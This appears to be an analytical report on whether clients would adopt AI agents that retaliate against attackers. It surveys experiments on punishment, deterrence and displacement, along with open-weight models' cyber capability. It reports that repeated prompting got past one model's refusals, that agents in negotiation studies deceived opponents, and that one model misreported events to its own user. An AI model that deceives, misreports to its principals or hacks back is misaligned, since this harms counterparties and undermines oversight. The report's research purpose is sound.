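People with a more capable protector were less willing to retaliate, but Wilke's explanation is that the alarm made them more afraid of going to prison for vigilantism. If so, the finding supports the proliferation argument less than it first appears to. The police now had alarm owners' names and addresses on file, and the police logo on the alarm was a daily reminder of this. A second experiment, which gave people different information, also pointed to fear of prison rather than satisfaction with the police. Calling neighbours for help during an attack is legal, and alarm owners were no less inclined to do it. If they had simply come to prefer the police, they should have wanted less of that help too.

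So the police seem to have reduced private retaliation by deterring the people they protected from retaliating. An AI company can't imprison a customer who switches to a retaliatory agent, but the state can prosecute a customer who hacks back. Laws against hacking back may therefore do more to stop firms from retaliating than anything a protector does to attackers.

The households also accepted this restraint readily. Only 27 of the 358 people in the first survey weren't interested in an alarm, even though having one made them easier for the police to identify. Wilke suggests they were willing to give up some freedom to punish in return for protection from heavily armed criminals, whom mobs rarely confront. A protector may be able to keep clients who want more revenge than it allows, provided it deals with threats they can't handle alone.

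Wilke measured stated willingness and avoided asking about actual participation, so that nobody would have to admit to a crime. The experiment also improved a weak protector, and weakening a good one might not have the opposite effect. Other experiments have had mixed results, and in some a stronger state seems to have strengthened its informal rivals. Distrust of the police may not be enough to produce vigilantes. *Community, Authorities, and Support for Vigilantism* argues that support for vigilantism depends on both distrust of law enforcement and trust in one's community. People with no trusted alternative may just put up with bad policing.

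### Hiring an enforcer

Researchers can't ethically stop a city's police from punishing criminals, so they study games in which they can remove punishment. They usually use the public goods game, in which members of a group pay into a common pot. The experimenter increases the money in the pot and shares it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. The group does best if everyone pays, but each member does better by free-riding, which means keeping their own money while taking a share of everyone else's.

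In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) had 192 people play versions of this game in groups of four. Each player had five tokens per round. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it, or $2 to each of the four members if the player contributed it. Including a fixed payment of $1, each player earned $16 if nobody contributed and $41 if everyone contributed all their tokens. A free-rider who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned $46.

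In one version, players could punish each other privately by spending $1 to take $3 from another member. In another, the group could also hire an enforcer for $2 in total, a computer program that fined only the member who had contributed the least. If that member contributed one token and the next lowest contributed four, the free-rider would gain $9 by holding back, but the program would take $12, leaving them $3 behind the next lowest. Everyone therefore wanted to contribute a little more than somebody else, and the whole group could escape fines only if everyone contributed everything.

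Two sets of players started with ten rounds of private punishment. One set then played ten more rounds under the same rules, while the other could also hire the enforcer, and did so 72% of the time. These are the averages per player for the last ten rounds:

| Condition | Cost of private punishment | Tokens paid in (out of 5) | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer available | $4.74 | 2.33 | $22.89 |
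| Enforcer available and hired | $0.63 | 4.55 | $36.14 |
| Enforcer available but not hired | $2.08 | 1.37 | $20.77 |

Across all groups that could hire the enforcer, private punishment cost $1.03 per player, less than a quarter of the amount in groups that couldn't. This is good evidence that a punishing protector can reduce private retaliation, although each set of groups contained only 36 people. Players weren't simply switching to cheaper punishment, since a dollar of fines cost them 33 cents when they punished privately and an average of 51 cents when the enforcer was available.

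But the enforcer also left private punishers with much less to punish, since groups that hired it contributed nearly everything. A protector that prevented free-riding without fining anyone, perhaps by shutting free-riders out, might have had the same effect, but Andreoni and Gee did not test one. Their result is therefore hard to apply to a non-retaliating AI agent, which still blocks attacks, because the groups without an enforcer had no protection beyond members punishing each other.

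There is weaker evidence for the reverse, that people retaliate more when they lack an enforcer. Groups that didn't hire the enforcer spent over three times as much on private punishment as groups that did. But they had chosen not to hire it or had failed to raise the money, so their members may have been less cooperative, and they also had more free-riding to punish. Even so, they spent less than half as much on private punishment as groups that never had the option, which Andreoni and Gee found especially surprising. If lacking an enforcer were enough to make people retaliate, groups that didn't hire one should have punished at least as much as groups that never could.

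Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let eight groups of five people punish free-riders both centrally and privately. Before learning who had paid into the pot, players could pay €0.50 towards a "police". Every free-rider then lost €1 for each player who had paid for the police. After seeing the contributions, players could also spend €0.50 to fine a free-rider €1.

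For the first ten rounds, players made little use of either method. Then the experimenters changed the rules so that people who paid into the pot but didn't help to punish faced the same fines as free-riders. Support for the police rose sharply. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group chose the police 87.5% of the time on average, and private punishment fell almost to zero.

Other groups had only private punishment, and they didn't use it significantly more, so central punishment doesn't seem to have driven it out. A majority of their members chose it in just 27% of the last ten rounds, since most people were cooperating anyway.

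The police were also expensive, because players paid for them even when there was nobody to punish. In groups where central punishment was the only kind available, requiring everyone to support it reduced earnings by about a third. Much of the effect again came from compulsion, as in Wilke's township, but a company selling AI protection can't fine people who decline to subscribe.

### Leaving a group that cannot punish

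The proliferation argument depends on clients leaving a protector that won't punish. An experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, published in 2006, let people make a similar move. In each of 30 rounds, 84 players in groups of 12 chose between a community where members could punish and reward each other and one where they couldn't. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes the original results and reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries.

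In the first round of the original experiment, only 36.9% of players chose the community with punishment, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 92.9% had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.29 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.21 among the few left in the other community, and earned more as a result. The replication met all its preset criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 63.9% of players ended up in the community with punishment, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that community did not earn significantly more.

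This is the best laboratory evidence that people will abandon a group that can't punish. But most of those who moved don't seem to have done so in order to punish anyone. Only about a fifth of the high contributors in the punishing community punished low contributors. The rest benefited from other people's fear of punishment and left the punishing to someone else. Participants could also see the average earnings in both communities before each choice, which made the advantage of moving obvious. Customers choosing between AI agents will rarely have such a clear comparison.

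Punishment in this game also worked on people who had joined the community and accepted its rules. The river-level firm's competitor has not agreed to anything, and an agent that punished it would make the firm's other rivals more cooperative only if they heard about the punishment and believed they could be next. As in the hired-enforcer experiment, the community without punishment offered no other defence against free-riders.

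People may want punishment without wanting to leave it to individuals. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which players chose among several systems and universally rejected ordinary private punishment in favour of two alternatives. In one, members punished each other but first had a chance to agree on how everyone ought to behave. In the other, an elected judge punished members. A retaliatory agent that answers only to its owner looks more like the system they rejected.

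### Small stakes and uncertain offenders

Andreoni and Gee's players took home an average of $28, so nobody faced ruin, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, which left little opportunity for a feud. People could be angrier after larger losses, but also more afraid to act against a larger opponent. Private punishment seems to be rarer outside the laboratory, where, as Traulsen and colleagues point out, we hardly ever see commuters assaulting fare-dodgers.

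Players in these experiments also knew exactly how much each member had contributed, whereas the river-level firm may never be sure who sent its junk queries. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) studied uncertainty about who deserves punishment in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*. Ten players chose between a community with no punishment, one with private punishment, and one with a central authority. The authority was another participant, who earned more when that community's members contributed more. Reports of each player's contribution were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the condition.

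With 50% accuracy, a player who contributed everything looked like a free-rider half the time. Less accurate reports also mean that deterrence requires larger fines. If *λ* is the chance that a report is accurate, the fine needed to deter a selfish player, for a given report, is proportional to 1/(11*λ* − 1), where 11 is the number of different amounts a player could contribute. Cutting the accuracy from 100% to 50% makes the necessary fine about 2.2 times as large. Innocent people will pay many of these fines.

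Imperfect information made private punishment less popular. The central authority became the most popular choice only when information was poor and the authority took care not to punish cooperative people. With perfect information, it did no better than private punishment. This weakens the case that clients of AI agents will rush to retaliate, since many cyberattacks come from people the clients can't identify. The result doesn't show that clients would be content with no punishment, because the players were drawn to an authority that punished carefully. A non-retaliating agent can partly meet that demand by giving its evidence to the police, if the police will act on it.

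## When would a user gain from an agent that retaliates?

A client considering replacing its non-retaliating agent has to weigh the attacks a retaliatory agent would prevent against what that agent would cost. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for AI agents, but a simple formula shows which matter most, and research on car theft and the Sicilian mafia gives some idea of how they behave.

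### The client's decision

Let *L* be the client's loss from an attack, *a*₀ the yearly chance of an attack if it keeps its non-retaliating agent, and *a*₁ the chance if it gets a retaliatory one. Let *c* be the price of the retaliatory agent (not the harm done by a punisher, as in the attacker's calculation earlier). Let *r* be what the client can expect to lose by using the agent, through hitting the wrong party, counter-retaliation (a strike back by the party it punished) and legal liability. The client gains if

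*L* × (*a*₀ − *a*₁) > *c* + *r*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a long outage would lose the river-level firm its contract, at a cost of $100,000. In thousands of dollars, *L* is 100. The firm's present agent leaves a 20% chance each year of an attack that causes such an outage, and a retaliatory agent would cut this to 8%. The new agent costs 3 a year. Mistakes add an expected cost of 1, counter-retaliation 2 and liability 3, so *r* is 6. The firm gains 100 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 12 and pays 3 + 6 = 9, so it ends up 3 ahead.

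That margin is thin. The agent has to bring the chance of attack below 11%, so it must prevent almost half of the attacks the old agent would have allowed. The liability figure of 3 could stand for a 3% chance of a $100,000 court judgment. If the chance were 6%, the total cost would be 12 and the firm would gain nothing. Even if the agent were free, the firm would still expect to lose 6 from using it.

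The agent's side effects also depend on how well it deters. If adversaries ignore its threats, it has to retaliate often, and so makes more mistakes and provokes more counter-attacks. A poor deterrent is therefore likely to have a high *r* as well as a high *a*₁.

The formula counts only the client's own costs, so a client may gain from an agent that harms outsiders. It also leaves out the satisfaction of revenge, which could lead some people to buy an agent that loses them money.

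### Will the adversary know?

If adversaries can't tell that the firm has a retaliatory agent, they will attack as often as before, so *a*₁ stays at 0.20 and the firm pays 9 for nothing. It would probably lose more than 9, since the agent would retaliate against more attacks than the estimate of *r* allowed for.

In practice, only some adversaries will know about the agent. If a share *v* of them know, the chance of attack is 0.20 − 0.12*v* and the firm's gain is 12*v*. The purchase pays only if more than three quarters of the firm's potential attackers know about it.

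Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why it matters so much that an adversary knows its victim will retaliate. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the victim worse off, and by then the threat has already failed to prevent the attack. A sensible victim may therefore let the matter drop, and an adversary that expects this won't believe the threat. Schelling's answer was for the victim to give up the freedom to back down and make sure the adversary knows it. One way to do this is to hand the decision to someone who will want to carry out the threat, as extortionists do when they employ thugs. A firm that is reluctant to retaliate could use a retaliatory agent in the same way.

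Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied a similar idea to business in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). An owner can get a manager to sell more than the owner would by basing the manager's pay partly on sales instead of only on profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $100 a unit, and the price in dollars is 220 minus the total number of units sold. If both owners run their own firms, each sells 40 units and makes $1,600. If one owner publicly hires a manager whose pay depends enough on sales, that firm sells 60 units and makes $1,800, while the rival's best reply is to cut back to 30 units and make $900. But the rival's owner can hire such a manager too. When both owners set their managers' pay to maximize their own profits, each firm sells 48 units and makes only $1,152.

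The strategy works only if the rival knows about the manager's pay. A rival that didn't know would keep selling 40 units while the manager sold 55, and the owner's profit would fall from $1,600 to $1,375. Like the river-level firm with its invisible agent, the owner would lose money on aggression that didn't make anyone back down. Even visible aggression can be the wrong choice. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners do better with managers who are less aggressive than the owners are.

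Delegation can also support cooperation when everyone knows the contracts between players and their agents. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that, in such games, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome no player would want to depart from. Two firms that could inspect each other's agents might therefore choose agents that cooperate.

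*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which a player benefits from an agent that the other side can't observe, even though the player could have acted in person. Whether this happens depends on whether the player gives the agent an incentive or an instruction, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out. Repetition seems the most relevant to AI agents. An attacker that returns to the same target every week will learn that the target retaliates, but one that attacks thousands of strangers once each may never learn this.

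A firm could speed this up by announcing that it retaliates, but retaliation is usually illegal. If the firm hacks back, a notice on its website would lower *a*₁ but also raise *r* by helping a prosecutor. Firms without a retaliatory agent could post the same notice, so attackers would have reason to doubt it. The firm can safely advertise lawful steps such as suing or ending dealings, but many non-retaliating agents could also support these.

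### Hidden trackers and marked cars

Car theft provides unusually good evidence on what happens when criminals can or can't see who has protection. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the company switches the transmitter on remotely and the police follow the signal. A car with Lojack looks the same as any other, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available, and more modestly in the rest of the state. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. Other factors may have contributed to such large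 declines, but Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, so a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation.

People who bought Lojack car trackers got less than a tenth of the total benefit. Thieves became warier of all cars, so owners without a tracker got the same reduction in risk for free. Ayres and Levitt concluded that the market would supply too few trackers.

The same problem would discourage clients from buying retaliatory agents. Suppose a third of the firms in an industry have one, and attackers know this but can't tell which firms they are. If the reduction in attacks is shared equally, every firm's chance of attack falls from 20% to 16%. The firms with agents have paid 9 each but face the same risk as the others. A firm considering an agent would gain almost nothing from buying it, because one more agent hardly changes the average risk. Lojack owners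 at least had a good chance of getting their cars back, whereas a firm usually recovers nothing by disabling an attacker's computers.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied a programme in which Ford fitted the device to all new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers ran large campaigns publicising which models had it. Thefts of those cars fell by about 55%, but most of the prevented thefts seem to have been replaced by thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states, especially cars of the same models. This shift of attacks from protected targets to less protected ones is called displacement. Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant change in distant states, or among unprotected cars in the states with the programme.

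He also found that the effect on thefts stayed roughly constant even as many cars lost protection. Ford paid for the first year of the recovery service, after which owners could renew it for about $100 a year. Many didn't, and coverage fell from 100% of new cars to 40% of three-year-old ones. A target may therefore deter attackers because it belongs to a group with a reputation for being protected. A firm in an industry known for retaliation might get much of the benefit without buying an agent that retaliates, which weakens the case for buying one.

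Lojack is imperfect evidence about retaliation because it combines denial with punishment. In Gonzalez-Navarro's model, a thief steals a car when

*B* × (1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*,

where *B* is what a buyer of stolen cars will pay, *P* the chance of being caught with the car, *J* the cost of going to jail and *C* the cost of the theft. Raising *P* makes the thief less likely to be paid and more likely to go to jail, and the data don't separate the two effects. The police also did the catching. The car owners never retaliated themselves, so the studies are better evidence on visibility and displacement than on what private retaliation would achieve.

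### How acquisition could spread

Suppose attackers can tell which firms have retaliatory agents, as thieves could in Mexico, and that every attack those firms avoid falls on a firm without one. Once a third of the firms have these agents, their chance of being attacked is 8%, and the chance for every other firm has risen from 20% to 26%. A firm without an agent would then gain 100 × (0.26 − 0.08) = 18 from buying one, instead of 12.

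This can bring in clients that would otherwise never have bought an agent. A cautious firm with an *r* of 12 would face a total cost of 15, so it would refuse at first, when the gain was 12, but accept when the gain reached 18. If half the firms armed, the unarmed half would face a 32% chance of attack and the gain would be 24. Once every firm has armed, attackers have no easier targets left. If they carry on with the same number of attacks, each firm is back at a 20% chance of attack and has also paid for an agent. But no firm can safely give up its agent, because it would then be the only easy target.

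In *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, Bandiera (2002) describes a similar trap in nineteenth-century Sicily. After feudalism was abolished in 1812, the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. Banditry was common, and the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, so landowners paid the mafia to guard their property. Each landowner who bought protection deflected thieves onto the neighbours, so each was better off buying it whether or not the others did. In her model, the landowners as a class would have been better off if nobody had bought it.

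The model also implies that the mafia should have done better where more landowners competed for its services. Bandiera checked this against a parliamentary survey from 1881 covering 70 towns, and found that the mafia was more likely to be active where land was more divided. She calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not a rigorous test of it. Other scholars explain the link by the supply of protectors, since the end of feudalism also put the barons' armed guards out of work, free to sell their services. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using a correlation across towns.

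In the model, the mafia prefers not to protect everyone, even if protection is cheap to provide, because landowners pay more when some of their neighbours go without. A company selling retaliatory agents might have the same incentive to limit sales to keep its price up. Open-weight models make this harder because anyone can copy them, so no single seller controls the supply. Retaliation could then spread further than the mafia wanted protection to.

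Displacement depends on attackers being willing to switch targets. A criminal gang looking for any company that will pay a ransom can easily move on to another, but the river-level firm's competitor gains only if that particular feed is slow. Retaliatory agents are therefore most likely to spread among the victims of opportunistic crime. But opportunistic criminals are often abroad and hard to identify, so a retaliatory agent would have more trouble finding them than a local competitor.

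### How an AI agent differs from a nuclear weapon

The comparison with nuclear weapons can mislead because the costs of acquisition are so different.

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Retaliatory AI agent | Effect on the proliferation argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Typically billions of dollars for a programme | Often tens of dollars or less for a long attack run | Strengthens it |
| Time to acquire | Usually years | Perhaps days, once a capable model is available | Mostly strengthens it |
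| Secrecy | Hard to hide during development, easy to demonstrate afterwards | Easy to hide, hard to demonstrate safely | Works in both directions |
| Reversibility | Slow and costly to give up | The client can delete it at once, but developers can't recall released weights | Works in both directions |
| Protector's leverage | Often considerable | Little if the client runs its own model | Strengthens it |

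Running an agent is already cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the cost of long simulated cyberattacks. A run that processed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models that customers can use only through their developer. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was also less capable in these simulations, so the cheapest run bought a weaker attack. The running cost is only part of *c*, because the client must also set up and supervise the agent.

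A lower price for the agent doesn't reduce *r*, the expected cost of mistakes, counter-retaliation and lawsuits, and in the example *r* was twice as large as *c*. As agents get cheaper, the client's decision depends more on whether retaliation works and what happens when it goes wrong.

Clients can acquire a retaliating agent quickly, so they avoid the dangerous years of building that held West Germany back, but they also have less reason to prepare early. An ally that fears losing its protector in ten years may have to start a nuclear programme now, while a client can keep its non-retaliating agent and, if attacks get worse, download one that retaliates. Hedging requires almost nothing of AI clients, and many may never go beyond it.

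Secrecy lets a client acquire an agent without alarming its adversaries or its protector, but the agent can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. A nuclear state can test a bomb, and other states will detect the test. The river-level firm has no comparable way to prove what its agent can do without attacking someone. The possible damage is also much smaller than from a nuclear bomb, so the threat will deter an adversary only if it thinks retaliation is quite likely.

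Clients are more willing to try an agent they can easily delete, but being able to delete it also makes the threat of retaliation less credible, for the reason Schelling gave. If the firm can switch off its agent whenever retaliation becomes inconvenient, an adversary may expect it to do so. The firm could make the agent harder to stop, but it would then have less control over the agent's mistakes. By contrast, developers of open-weight models can't withdraw a model once they have published it, which AISI describes as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

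A client that runs its own model also escapes most of the leverage that kept some US allies from building weapons. AISI notes that monitoring, user bans and output filters all require control over access to the model. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

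### How far behind are open-weight models?

If the developers of closed models all refuse to let their agents retaliate, a client that wants an agent that will has to use an open-weight model. How much capability it gives up depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured this gap for general ability between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always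 release their best models.

Cyber skills matter more for retaliation by hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 16, 2026. The finding doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

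A model that lags by some months can still be much less capable. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't have got the same results from them.

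Closed models have improved a great deal since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match this, and AISI had already cautioned that its lag figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

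However, a client only needs a model that can hurt its particular adversary, not the best model available. Starting with access to a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but many small businesses don't have any either. Epoch AI also lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The river-level firm's competitor might well be vulnerable to an agent of this kind. An adversary that protects itself with the latest closed models would be a much harder target, and it is also the kind most able to strike back.

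These tests measure whether a model can break into a system it is told to attack. A retaliatory agent also has to work out who attacked its client. An agent that is good at breaking in but poor at identifying attackers would be cheap to buy, but using it would be expensive because the client would be liable for every innocent party it attacked.

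## Do people choose more aggressive AI agents when they can?

A client that cares only about money will get a retaliatory agent if it expects to make more money with one. Real clients may also want revenge or control, or an agent they wouldn't be ashamed of. There doesn't seem to be an experiment in which people choose between an agent that retaliates and one that doesn't. Researchers have instead studied how people use and instruct agents that bargain for them, and how AI models behave when another player cheats them.

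Most of this work measures tough bargaining or deception. Suppose the river-level firm sends an agent to renew its contract with the public body that pays for the sensors. The agent might bargain hard by opening with a high price and conceding slowly, or deceive the other side by inventing a rival bidder. Neither tactic harms anyone in return for an attack. A manager who wants a tough or even dishonest negotiator may still not want an agent that breaks into a competitor's machines and exposes the firm to prosecution.

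### People like to keep a veto

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 people online and put them in groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined it. Players earned $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50.

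Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. In every game, players could also choose to act without the AI.

When players were asked which AI they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI at all. One player who liked the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." The gap between the adviser and the delegate was smaller in actual use. When the delegate was on offer, 65% of players let it make at least one proposal, while 72% used the adviser for at least one. People who say they want control may still hand over decisions when it is convenient.

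The delegate may also have been the better choice. In an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, groups of people without AI captured 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, but this was one of three such comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, and after correction for that the result was too weak to rule out chance (*p* = 0.10). The adviser and the coach made no clear difference, apparently because players, who could overrule the AI, changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious, even swaps.

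People's preference for control is a problem for anyone selling a retaliatory agent if, as Schelling argued, threats work best when the victim can't back down. An agent that its client couldn't veto would deter better, but fewer than one in five people preferred that kind of agent even for trading chips.

The experiment can't show whether people want an aggressive agent, because all three kinds of help came from one model, nobody attacked anyone, and only a few dollars were at stake. Someone attacked in the middle of the night might be glad to let a machine decide.

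### Agents that bargain harder than their users asked

A client can also end up with an aggressive agent without choosing one. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models in 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including selling a used car and dividing camping supplies. In one setting, both agents worked alone from a written description of what their users wanted. In another, one agent could consult its user during the talks and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

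OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played all of these users, so the experiment provides evidence about agents but little about what customers want.

Agents with a user bargained harder in most games. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven and averaged 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Their side's payout was 13.7% higher on average, although the change was not significant in two games. The gain disappeared when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so it depended on what the user told the agent.

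The agents also misrepresented their users' preferences more often. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of negotiations, up from 2.9%. In one case the user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Misrepresenting preferences was only weakly correlated with payout (0.08).

Other misconduct toward the opposing side, such as false statements about earlier offers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of negotiations and brought no measurable gain. Some of those statements may have been mistakes. The closest these agents came to a threat was an occasional bluff that they would turn to other buyers, who didn't exist. If an agent had walked away, the other side would have lost only the deal.

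Misbehavior rates differed widely between models. With a user present, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 53.4% of negotiations, mostly by misreporting events to its own user, while GPT-5.6 Terra misbehaved in 2.0%. A firm that switches models may therefore get a much less honest agent without asking for one.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) found a similar link between toughness and dishonesty in a game of conquest played by AI agents. Agents told to make ambitious demands deceived other players significantly more often than agents without that instruction. Neither experiment tested whether a request for toughness also makes agents more willing to retaliate, because the agents had no way to hit back at an attacker.

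### After a harsh opponent

The proliferation argument is about clients who feel unprotected. The experiments closest to that situation predate today's AI agents. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) reported that people became more willing to deceive after facing certain kinds of negotiating agent. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) presents this line of work in full, with three studies.

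In the last of these, participants chose the tactics of an agent that would negotiate with another person on their behalf, with real money at stake. Before sending it out, they negotiated against what they believed to be someone else's agent, and could then revise their choices. The researchers secretly varied how unpleasant this negotiation was. After just this one negotiation, people who had faced a tough negotiator were much more willing to let their own agent lie and manipulate emotions.

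The two other studies asked people about their past negotiating experience. People with more experience endorsed deception more, and so did people whose experience had been more negative. These are correlations, so dishonest people may have had worse negotiations. The experiment with the tough opponent doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided who faced that opponent.

Mell and colleagues suggest three reasons why a bad experience might have this effect. People may learn new tricks, want to punish poor behaviour, or come to see negotiation as dishonest. Only the desire to punish resembles a demand for retaliation. If people mainly learned that everyone lies, they were adapting to the rules as they now understood them and might not want to hurt anybody.

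The studies also didn't offer retaliation as an option. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) lists the tactics they covered, including aggressive pressure, lies, withholding information and feigned anger, along with friendlier ones such as building rapport. Participants who wanted revenge could only choose harsher bargaining tactics. Even a tough negotiator is a mild adversary, since it breaks no rules and takes only what the other side has agreed to give up.

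Even so, the researchers drew a conclusion much like the proliferation argument. Emma Young, in an article for the British Psychological Society, reports their warning that designers who avoid deceptive agents could leave users unsatisfied and hurt adoption. The claim is plausible, but the participants were adjusting the settings of an agent they already had, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have switched from a restrained agent to another product, paid more for it, or accepted legal risk to use it.

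Earlier work had pointed the other way. Mell and colleagues report that de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found, in several tasks including negotiation, that people who programmed an agent in advance treated others more fairly than people who acted for themselves. One explanation is that programming makes people think about broad goals such as fairness, whereas someone in the middle of a dispute reacts to the latest insult. But Mell's group found that people who were told they were programming an agent endorsed more deception than people who were told they were stating their own preferences. The difference was clearest among people with little negotiating experience.

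These results may be compatible, since someone could divide money fairly without telling the truth, or the reverse. People might also set generous rules in advance and abandon them once someone has treated them badly. In that case, a client that chose its agent during a quiet month would pick a more restrained one than a client that chose the morning after an attack. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

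How people give instructions seems to matter too. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines in tasks where cheating paid, such as reporting the result of a die roll. People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal or train it on examples than when they had to spell out what it should do. Machines were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A client might likewise tell its agent to make sure that the competitor doesn't try this again, without ever ordering a reprisal.

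People may also want different things for themselves than for everyone else. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred cars that protected passengers for themselves. By analogy, a client may approve of restraint in general and still want an aggressive agent of its own.

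The analogy could also support the opposite conclusion. If retaliatory agents work like hidden car trackers, which mostly benefit other owners, a selfish firm would want other firms to retaliate.

### How readily do models punish?

A client that wants a harsher agent may only need a different model. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, compared models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The models made almost 32,000 decisions across seven tournaments.

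One of their measures was how often a model cooperated immediately after its opponent had exploited it. These are the results from two tournaments in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round:

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited, mostly simple programs as opponents | Cooperated after being exploited, mostly AI models as opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Did not play | 62.6% |
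| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 9.1% |

Gemini was the least forgiving in both tournaments, but GPT-4o-mini forgave about three times as often in one as in the other. So a model's readiness to punish isn't fixed, and a buyer couldn't rely on a single score. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that their makers have since replaced. The experiment can't establish a lasting trait of each brand, though the news site 404 Media made the result sound like one in its headline, *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*.

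It's also doubtful that the measure captures punishment. A player who expects the opponent to defect again gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so self-protection alone would lead a model to defect. In the river-level example, such defection is more like refusing to deal with the competitor than like disabling its servers. It doesn't show whether the same model would accept a loss to harm an opponent after the danger had passed.

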